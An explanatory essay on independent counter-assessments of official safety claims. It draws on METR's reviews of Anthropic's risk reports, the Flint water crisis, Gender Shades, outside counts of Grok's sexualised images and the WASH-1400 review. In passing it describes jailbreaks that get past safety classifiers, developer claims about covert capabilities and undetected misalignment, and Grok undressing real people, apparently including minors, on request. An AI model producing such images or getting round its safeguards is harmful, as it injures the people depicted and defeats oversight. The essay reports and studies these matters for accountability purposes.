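# Independent counter-assessments as a check on official and industry AI safety claims

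## What a counter-assessment is and which AI claims it can check

A counter-assessment is a rival judgment on a question that a government or company has already answered in public, made by people outside its control. In AI, the question is usually how dangerous a system is or how well its developer has contained the danger. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rated the risk of catastrophe from the automation of its own research as low. METR, a non-profit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed an early-warning threshold it had set for itself.

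### Official claims and their challengers

An official claim is a published judgment about risk by a government body or by the developer of the system. The definition includes developers because, for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), their documents often serve the purpose that a regulator's findings serve in other industries. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

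Developers publish these judgments in several forms. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report is an argument, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose, while a safety case is an argument that one system is safe enough for a stated use. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3, which has four supporting claims, is that it is very unlikely that severe and pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. An outsider can accept the overall rating and still reject one of the claims behind it, much as METR accepted the rating for automated research but questioned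 the threshold.

The same chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review is not a counter-assessment, because Claude is Anthropic's own model and Anthropic controls it. Assessors must also be free to reach a different conclusion and make it public. The industry usually uses the term "third-party evaluation" for testing or review by an outside body, often at the developer's invitation. Such an evaluation counts as a counter-assessment only if the outside body can publicly contradict the developer.

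Whether a review meets the definition depends more on its contract than on anyone's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the three METR researchers kept all their conclusions, but a hostile review on those terms might never have appeared, and readers would not have known it existed. For the November work, Anthropic held a narrower redaction right, which let it remove only non-public information before publication. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding relied heavily on the removed material. Those terms are enough to meet the definition, but they still limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic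 in October 2026* (2026) was a companion study that went beyond Anthropic's text, and in it the evaluators could share their main conclusions but not most of the evidence they had found most informative.

A commissioned audit differs from a counter-assessment in that the client hires the auditor and agrees the scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper divides this work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or a company. Counter-assessors do both. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence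 the timing, scope and publication of outside work that draws on non-public information. An auditor who controls the work and has the right to publish it could produce a counter-assessment, but a private report to the board does not count as one.

A regulator's inspectors have the legal power to demand records and order changes, whereas a counter-assessor can only ask and persuade. The inspectors' conclusions are themselves official claims, which others may dispute.

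Criticism can be correct without any access or method. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report and had not done so. (The trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale.) This is a fair complaint about procedure, but it provides no second answer to the question of how large the risk is. A blog post can be a counter-assessment if it answers the official question and shows its reasoning, as Cotra (2026) did in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from METR's published findings and Anthropic's policy that the company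 appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

The line between independent assessors and the bodies whose claims they check is not always clear. METR, based in Berkeley, is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they supply it with access and computing credit. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models in cooperation with their developers, often before release. It is a third-party evaluator of those models, but also a government body that makes official claims of its own. Other assessors include university researchers, smaller non-profits such as Apollo Research and SaferAI, and campaign groups. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessment still relies on public information and publicly available products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development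 inside frontier labs* announced a plan for embedded assessment, in which evaluators from several organisations would work inside the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Outsiders can most easily check claims about what a model can do, since anyone with an account can test a released model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November 2026, presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and reports that those abilities are also getting harder to measure. One success in such a test refutes a claim that a model cannot do something, but even many failures do not prove the claim, because a better prompt, further training or better tools might have drawn the ability out. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*,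 which the UK AI Security Institute published before it took its current name, admits that the institute's staff had a long way to go before they could claim to get the most out of a system that a determined user might.

Claims that safeguards hold are lopsided in the same way, since a single working jailbreak (a prompt or trick that gets past the safeguards) counts against them. Anthropic has run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, on its biological weapons classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced in October 2026 that the company's own jailbreak-finding method had met a goal of matching or exceeding all the bounty hunters combined. The company had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The hunters were outsiders, but Anthropic ran the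 contest and judged the comparison, so a counter-assessor would want to see both sets of jailbreaks and how the company weighted them. Outsiders also miss things. A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), drew attention to an eleven-month gap in a classifier, but the blogger had not noticed the gap before Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report.

Claims about whether a developer has crossed a threshold are harder to check, because they depend on a definition as well as a measurement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a policy under which Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration likely. An outsider with the right data can check the observed pace, but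 the expected pace is a forecast, and METR could not pass on some of Anthropic's forecasts. An outsider also needs to know what the claim is about. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. A day later, it told investors in its prospectus that the company had met it. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card concerned a single model and the prospectus concerned the direction of the company's research.

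Checking whether a company keeps its own rules is closer to legal work. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, in September 2023, and has a separate policy under which staff can report breaches without retaliation. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, so anyone who alleges a breach has to establish which version applied at the time. They also have to separate duties from permissions. For example, the trust was allowed but not required to request an external review, so its decision not to request one was not a breach.

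A counter-assessment can also check a government body's conclusions about a model. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, currently test models before release. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that this testing had identified safety issues that developers then addressed before launch. A sceptic would have trouble finding out how serious those issues were, because the product on sale is the repaired version. The UK institute's staff described an evaluation as a snapshot and thought the science too young to certify any system as safe. A counter-assessor should judge a government body on the claim it made, which is usually narrower than the headline about it.

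### From evidence to a changed judgment

Other fields have used counter-assessments for longer. When a state reports to a United Nations human rights committee, non-governmental groups can submit a shadow report, also called an alternative report, which the committee reads alongside the government's own. Some laws require an official study of a project's environmental effects, called an environmental impact statement, before the project can be approved. Opponents, affected communities or outside scientists have sometimes produced an alternative impact statement on the same project. In citizen science, people who are not professional scientists do some or all of the measurement or research, for instance by sampling the air beside a plant whose owner reports no problem.

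These practices and AI counter-assessments share a chain of steps, any of which can fail. Assessors need evidence, and where only the developer holds it, they need access to models, staff or records. They review the official argument and rework its calculations where they can. Readers will ask about their independence, meaning who pays them and what else ties them to the company, and about their credibility, meaning how much a rival finding should influence a decision-maker. Assessors have little control over the remaining steps. Someone with authority has to give them a hearing, the claimant has to reply, and the judgment has to change if the finding warrants it. Citizen science offers the most lessons about evidence, while shadow reports are relevant to getting a hearing and impact statements to the duty to reply.

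Uptake is what the claimant or an authority does because of a counter-assessment. It has four grades:

1. No reply. The official claim stands and nobody defends it. A rebuttal that leaves the claim as it was ranks just above this, since it at least puts the claimant's reasons on record.
2. A changed text. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines that the updated review anticipated.
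3. A changed estimate or safeguard. The repairs that developers made after the British and American pre-release tests belong here.
4. A changed decision. A developer delays, restricts or withdraws a model, or a government refuses to approve or buy it.

The grades measure how much changed, but not why. Anthropic's threshold is a good test, even though only the estimate has changed so far, since the company was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced the result. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic filed an amendment saying it had met the threshold.

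METR's report may have prompted Anthropic's shift, as the dates suggest, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic had begun to move before METR published, and it cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, whereas METR had reviewed the July models. Anthropic's doubt also predated the review. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had already written in the private version of its August report that it might plausibly exceed a factor of two. New data could have moved both organisations at once, and Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, had its own reasons to disclose. However, METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic had to read METR's text to redact it. The company therefore very probably knew the findings before the public did, and they may have influenced even its warning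 of 2 November.

Better evidence that an assessment caused a change would be a reply that names the finding, or a revision that matches a specific point nobody else had raised. Dated drafts also help, which is one reason METR's practice of publishing both versions of a review, with an account of the differences, is valuable. A comparison with developers who faced the same news but had no assessor would help more, but there are so few frontier developers that this is rarely possible.

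A review can have an effect even if nothing changes after it is published. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. In that case the assessors find little wrong, and it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of concluding that the review had no effect.

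## Gathering evidence without the developer's help

People without access to an organisation's records can still measure what those records describe. Citizen scientists have long done this with water and air, and researchers do something similar when they send requests to a public AI product. Whether anyone has to take their figures seriously depends partly on how well they measure and partly on rules that the organisation being checked often writes.

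### Lead in Flint's water

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began using water from the Flint River to save money. Nobody added the chemicals that keep pipes from corroding, so lead leached from old pipes and solder into the water. For more than a year the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, the state regulator, assured residents that the water was safe.

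The department relied on tests under the federal Lead and Copper Rule, which requires cities to sample water from homes at high risk of lead. If the 90th percentile of the results is above 15 parts per billion (ppb), meaning that more than 10% of samples exceed that level, the city has to warn the public and control corrosion. It may also have to replace lead pipes.

Flint collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015. Eight of them (11.3%) exceeded 15 ppb, and the 90th percentile was 18 ppb. The department then told the city to remove two samples, one of 104 ppb and one of 20 ppb. That left six of 69 samples (8.7%) above 15 ppb, and the city reported a 90th percentile of 11 ppb.

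Accounts of the case differ slightly because there are several ways to compute a percentile. Langkjær-Bain, in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*, puts the figures at almost 19 ppb before the removal and 12 after. *Beware the Argument*, a post on the statistics blog Theory meets practice, replies that the rule implies the simple method used above, with no interpolation between neighbouring results, so the first figure should be 18. For 69 samples the same method gives 13 ppb, not the 11 that the city reported. These differences don't change the verdict on the full set or the reduced one, but they do matter to what the verdict would have been if the state had removed only one sample.

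| Samples kept | Above 15 ppb | 90th percentile, simple method | 90th percentile, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 8 (11.3%) | 18 ppb | 18.8 ppb |
| 70 (either disputed sample removed) | 7 (10.0%) | 13 ppb | 15.5 ppb |
| 69 (both removed) | 6 (8.7%) | 13 ppb | about 12 ppb |

Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) gave the 15.5 figure and concluded that the city would still have been over the limit with one sample gone. But seven out of 70 is exactly 10%, and the rule requires action only above 10%, so by the simple method removing either sample was enough to bring the city within the limit. This favours the state, because it had to justify only one of the two exclusions.

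The state gave a reason for excluding each sample, according to Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015). The 104 ppb sample came from LeeAnne Walters's home, which had a water filter, and the rules exclude filtered homes because a filter may lower the reading. The 20 ppb sample came from a business, and the rules call for homes. Elin Betanzo, formerly of the drinking water office at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), answered that any result the city had collected should count. Her objection is reasonable, but a larger problem is that the state applied the eligibility rules to two high results and not to the low ones. The city had claimed that every home it sampled had a lead service line, the pipe that joins a house to the main, but officials later admitted that they did not know which homes had them. Barry Nussbaum, a former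 chief statistician at the EPA, pointed out to Langkjær-Bain that some of the low results may also have come from filtered homes or businesses.

Records that outsiders obtained make the official test look worse. ACLU of Michigan's *Lead Astray*, based on the civil liberties group's freedom-of-information requests, found that only 13 of the 71 homes were among the 100 that the city had tested in 2014. According to a court brief filed by Concerned Pastors for Social Action and other plaintiffs in March 2016, the department told the city five days before the testing period closed that the city's results so far were over the limit and that it hoped more samples were on the way. The city sent in fifteen more, all below 15 ppb. If those fifteen are among the 71, they lowered the share of high results from one in seven to about one in nine before anyone removed any samples. The department denied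 wrongdoing, and its intentions remain disputed, but the residents' case did not depend on them.

The city had also told households to run their taps for five minutes before letting the water stand, which can wash lead out of the pipes before sampling. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. A study in Chicago found higher lead at most sites without flushing, but the difference was not statistically significant. When New York retested its schools without flushing, nine times as many outlets exceeded 15 ppb.

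Walters turned to Marc Edwards, a water engineer at Virginia Tech. In August 2015, Edwards's team and a group of residents handed out 300 sampling kits. Pieper, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* that residents returned 277. Each household let its water stand for at least six hours, then filled a one-litre bottle at normal flow. Residents sealed and signed the kits so that nobody could accuse them of tampering. The researchers, too, discarded some samples, but only where the address or the water's chemistry showed that the water had not come from Flint's system. In the remaining 268 homes, the 90th percentile for lead was 26.8 ppb, 17% of samples exceeded 15 ppb, and the highest reading was 158 ppb.

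These were volunteers, and worried households might have had worse water than most. But the sample had too few homes with lead service lines, the most important risk factor. City pipe records later identified only 32 of the homes (12%) as having them, while the rule requires at least half. To estimate what a proper official test would have found, the researchers combined those 32 homes with 32 randomly chosen homes that had other pipes, and repeated the draw ten times. The average 90th percentile was 31.7 ppb, about twice the limit. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 32 homes with lead lines and on records that are right about 82% of the time.

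Water tests cannot show whether anyone absorbed the lead. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, compared children's blood tests from before and after the switch. The share of under-fives with elevated lead rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. The increase was larger in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water, and there was no significant change outside the city, which is hard to reconcile with the state health department's view that the rise was seasonal. *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, a later federal study, found a smaller rise, from 3.1% to 5.0%, and a return to earlier levels once Flint went back to Detroit's water.

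The state changed its position only after doctors published the blood results. In the summer of 2015, a department spokesman had dismissed an EPA scientist who raised a warning as a "rogue employee". Hanna-Attisha and other doctors published their findings on 24 September, and state regulators insisted the same day that the water was safe, according to KSL's *A timeline of the water crisis in Flint, Michigan*. Flint Water Study's *MDEQ Mistakes and Deception Created the Flint Water Crisis*, a commentary by the Virginia Tech team, complained that the department was still calling the controversy "near-hysteria". The city issued a lead advisory on 25 September. Four days later, Governor Rick Snyder promised action, the state's first admission that lead was a problem, and on 16 October Flint returned to Detroit's water. The order of events suggests that evidence of harm to children moved officials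 more than the competing water-test figure had, although the earlier water tests also strengthened the blood study.

Flint reached the highest grade of uptake, a changed decision, about two months after residents took their samples. In *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016), a task force appointed by Snyder placed the main blame on the state and credited residents, outside experts and reporters with bringing the crisis to light. But most of the damage was already done. In Undark (2020), Edwards and his colleague Siddhartha Roy estimated from lead in the city's sewage solids that more than three quarters of the excess exposure had occurred from June to August 2014.

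The Virginia Tech team kept sampling, and by the summer of 2017 its results no longer differed from the official ones. An assessor is more credible about past errors in official figures if it also reports when those figures become accurate. The city's latest 90th percentile for lead, covering the second half of 2025, was 6 ppb, up 3 ppb from the previous period. State of Michigan's *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance* (2026) attributes the rise partly to the sampling of more business sites, a type of site the state had excluded in 2015.

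Citizen science in Flint also went wrong. In early 2016 Water Defense, an environmental group associated with the actor Mark Ruffalo, tested baths and showers with a floating sponge. Edwards's team objected that nobody had compared the sponge with an accepted method. It detected acetone in one home, which the resident traced to her nail polish remover. Edwards's team was competing with Water Defense for residents' trust, so the team's criticism deserves some caution. Still, a reading from a device with no known error rate cannot refute an official figure.

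### When the standard decides which data count

The Flint volunteers had an official limit and a sampling method they could copy. People who live beside refineries often have neither. When a smell or a flare alarms them, groups known as bucket brigades draw air into a bag inside a plastic bucket and send the bag to a laboratory. Around 2015, a bucket cost about $75, while the canister professionals use cost about $2,000.

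Ottinger argues in *Buckets of Resistance* that standardised practices gave these groups' results some legitimacy among experts, but that standards also let experts dismiss the results as irrelevant to assessing air quality. This was mostly because a bucket catches a few minutes of air, while regulators tend to judge air by averages over much longer periods, so even a very high reading may not break a limit.

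The regulators have a point, because people who sample only when the air smells bad cannot estimate an annual average. But an average can hide the short peaks that residents complain about. A bucket sample is good evidence against a claim that nothing escaped from the plant, but it does little to disprove a claim that the year's average was acceptable. University of Ottawa's *The Untapped Promise of Citizen Science for Environmental Policy* describes how bucket users developed their own ways to interpret short-term readings, which regulators could have adopted and improved. American regulators did not recognise these methods as innovations and focused on educating the volunteers.

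Louisiana has gone beyond ignoring such data and restricts what community groups may do with it, under its Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act of 2024. The EPA funded community monitoring under President Biden, especially in neighbourhoods next to industrial plants, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the state legislature passed the act in response to the growth in monitoring. Community groups typically use cheap sensors that do not follow the methods the EPA approves for regulatory monitors. Public Citizen's *Rise St. James v. Burdette* explains that groups face civil penalties if they collect, use or share air data in breach of the act. These could be million-dollar fines, according to the headline of AM 920 The Answer's *Louisiana stifles community air monitoring with threat of million-dollar fines*.

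In May 2025, six community groups sued state officials in federal court with Environmental Integrity Project's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). They argue that the act violates their First Amendment right to free speech and conflicts with federal law. The state asked the court to dismiss the case. Public Citizen, which represents the groups, replied that the groups have standing to sue and that the officials have no immunity. In Association for Advancing Participatory Sciences' *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), two scientific societies asked to file a brief supporting the groups that describes how community monitoring works and what it is useful for.

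Cheap sensors can mislead, and a false alarm about a chemical plant does harm, so the reliability mentioned in the act's title is a real concern. Requiring groups to publish their method and its margin of error would largely address it. Penalties for sharing data discourage groups from sharing even sound readings.

### Testing AI products that anyone can query

An AI service that is sold openly is easier to test than the air around a refinery, because the tester chooses the inputs. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested such services in *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by gender and skin type. They ran the photographs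 through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++.

Overall, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time. None of them erred on more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men's faces. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. A company could quote its overall accuracy truthfully and still mislead a buyer about how well the product would work for a particular customer.

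Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered. The difference suggests that naming companies is effective, but there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies also knew the test in advance, and a better score on a published set of photographs may not mean an equal improvement on other photographs. Amazon objected that the researchers had not used the latest version of its software.

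Gender Shades counted errors on inputs its auditors had picked, whereas outside counts of images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, measured what the public was getting. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of people, often to undress them, and Grok posted the results. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published by the research group AI Forensics on 5 January, analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger.

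Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. The New York Times (2026), in *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and a second to decide whether they were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the centre found 12,995 of these, or 65%, to be sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images that Grok made. The centre also found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales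 up to more than 23,000.

Each image in the centre's sample stands for about 230 on X. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 cases, and the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Misclassification could matter more than chance. If the centre's AI-assisted analysis wrongly flagged one ordinary image in twenty, that would add about 80,000 to the total. The 41% and 65% figures differ mostly because the newspaper counted only women and the centre counted everyone. Neither figure measures how many of the images depicted real people who had not agreed to them.

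X responded by limiting image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing real people afterwards. The centre found that 29 of the 101 images of children it had identified were still online on 15 January.

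The two big estimates cannot have caused these restrictions, since they appeared a week later. The AI Forensics count came early enough to have contributed, but by then the images were already causing outrage independently of any statistics. The New York Times notes that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations before it published.

The same caution applies to the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, AI tools that undress people in photographs. The EU added the ban to its AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July 2026, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The counts had been public for six months when the amendment took effect, so legislators could have used them, but they could equally have acted on the images or on complaints from victims.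 The dates don't show which they relied on, though a recital or committee report that cited one of the counts would be evidence that they used it.

### Account bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

A company can change an AI product while outsiders are testing it, a difficulty that Flint's residents did not face. Nobody can now repeat the January counts on the version of Grok that was running in early January. Any company that updates its software often can raise Amazon's objection about versions, and a tester may not know which version answered. Saving every input and output with its date helps, and so does running the same test again later, as Raji and Buolamwini did. A company can still reply that it has fixed the problem, but in doing so it concedes that the problem existed.

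The company can also shut the tester out. A safety test often means requesting things that the terms of service forbid, so a researcher looks much like an abuser and may lose the account. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch from researching sexualised AI images on the network, a problem he says goes well beyond Grok. Some companies also sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it had gathered data for reports on hate speech. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for what it had said, and X appealed. The centre still counted Grok's images two years later, but a university student or a small non-profit might not risk even a lawsuit that it would probably win.

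In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting an independent body decide who counts as a genuine researcher or hear appeals after a ban. Developers can reasonably worry that people who want dangerous answers will pose as researchers. Independent vetting addresses much of that concern, and the proposal does not require companies to tolerate harm to users or breaches of privacy. Its weakness is that a company under pressure could withdraw its promises.

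American law offers testers little help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on the trustworthiness of generative AI from the law against circumventing technical protections. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles, such as account bans, came from companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not affect. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

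The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data to study systemic risks. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request data that is not public. The Commission has enforced the duty to share public data, fining X €120 million in December 2025 partly for failing to meet it. This access is useful for counting what Grok posts on X, but much less so for testing a chatbot that belongs to no designated platform, because the act covers platforms' data and does not stop a developer from closing a tester's account.

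## Reworking the official calculation

Flint's residents challenged the official figures by collecting their own samples. A challenger can instead take the claimant's data and method and check whether the published conclusion follows from them. The claimant can't easily dismiss its own evidence. But the challenger has to obtain that evidence, sometimes through a lawsuit, and any errors in it carry over into the reanalysis. A reanalysis can therefore show that a conclusion lacks support without showing that the opposite is true.

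### Faults that reanalysis finds

Missing data distort a comparison when one side has more gaps than the other. An analyst can drop the incomplete records, estimate the missing values or treat them as zero, and each choice may give a different answer. Michigan's selective removal of high lead results was a related problem.

An analyst can also count every incident correctly but divide by the wrong total. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, 500 of which contain a dangerous request, and it gives a dangerous answer in 50 of those 500. It failed in 0.005% of all conversations but in 10% of those with a dangerous request, and only the second figure measures how often the safeguard fails when it is needed.

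Officials and developers often understate the uncertainty in their safety claims. A developer that sees no failures in 100 independent trials might report a failure rate of zero, but a system that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 about one time in twenty. The usual margin of error covers only this uncertainty due to chance. It leaves out errors in the assumptions behind each estimate, which carry through to the result when someone multiplies a dozen estimated probabilities together.

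A test set may differ from real use. Before Gender Shades, the test photographs were mostly of lighter-skinned people. A test set can also contain clues that users won't have when they need the prediction. For example, software that predicts a disease will look accurate if its inputs include the doctor's order for the treatment.

Finally, the summary may be misleading even if the calculation is reasonable. Few people read past the summary of a long technical report, so a misleading one can do more damage than an arithmetic error.

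### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of the risk of reactor accidents. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975 and published the final report, usually known as WASH-1400, that October.

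Serious accidents were too rare for their probability to be estimated from past cases, so Rasmussen's team calculated it from the failure rates of parts. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that accident. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both should happen together once in 100,000 years. This assumes that the two failures are independent. A fire that could cause both at once might make the accident many times more likely.

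WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In its press release, the NRC went further, announcing that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

A study group of the American Physical Society, chaired by Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara, had already reviewed the 1974 draft and had no confidence in its absolute probabilities. It also found that the draft greatly undercounted delayed cancer deaths because it left out most of the radiation people would absorb from contaminated ground after the first day. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued that fault trees could help engineers compare designs but could not supply trustworthy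 probabilities for rare disasters. In *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), the group challenged the government's use of the final report as proof that reactors were safe.

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House Interior Committee, also wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group under Lewis. Its members included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and critic of the study, and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. A sceptic might have expected a lenient review, because the NRC had chosen the reviewers and one of them, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of its research office a month before the group reported.

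Lewis's group criticised the study severely in places. The NRC's policy statement, which NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, lists the main findings. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the study had greatly understated their error bounds. The data were often thin, nobody could quantify failures with a common cause, and some of the statistical methods were questionable. The NRC had assured the public that the study team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments, but Lewis's group found that the team had ignored or evaded some of the cogent ones. It also found the study's report so unclear that outside reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary did not summarise the report at all, and that its purpose was to tell the public that reactors were safe compared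 with other risks.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send Lewis's report to everyone known to have received the original, and to find out which licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers. The retraction mattered because the summary was the part people used. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (March 1979) describes how widely people had quoted the summary as showing that reactors were extremely safe.

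However, the NRC kept the method and supported its wider use. It did so because Lewis's group had called WASH-1400 a substantial advance and the combination of fault and event trees the best tool available, given adequate data. NRC staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists had made a similar distinction.

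Accounts differed on how big a reversal this was. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast the following week, said the government had been forced to rethink how safe nuclear power was. The NRC told a correspondent who wrote to it that same week that it had accepted Lewis's report but had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400.

The review also left the size of the risk unsettled. In its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, EPRI agreed with Lewis's group on most issues but argued that the study had probably overstated the danger and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. EPRI worked for the utilities, so it had reason to prefer that answer, but Lewis's group had offered no competing number.

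Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped. One accident cannot show whether an estimated rate is right, but the accident changed American nuclear regulation so much that nobody can now tell what the Lewis review would have achieved on its own.

### A parallel team in West Germany

West Germany paid sceptics to make their own calculation while the official assessors were still working on theirs, whereas Lewis's group reviewed a finished study. The plant was the SNR-300 at Kalkar, a prototype fast breeder, a type of reactor designed to produce new fuel as it runs. In 1980 a commission of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, recommended comparing the SNR-300's risk with that of a modern pressurised water reactor, the standard design, and asked that scientists with differing views of the breeder take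 part.

The research ministry gave the main contract to Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a reactor safety organisation. GRS's *Risk-Oriented Analysis of the SNR-300* lists the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, where the breeder project had begun, among the participants. In July 1981 Jochen Benecke, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, received a subcontract for a parallel study and founded a research group, the FGSB, to carry it out.

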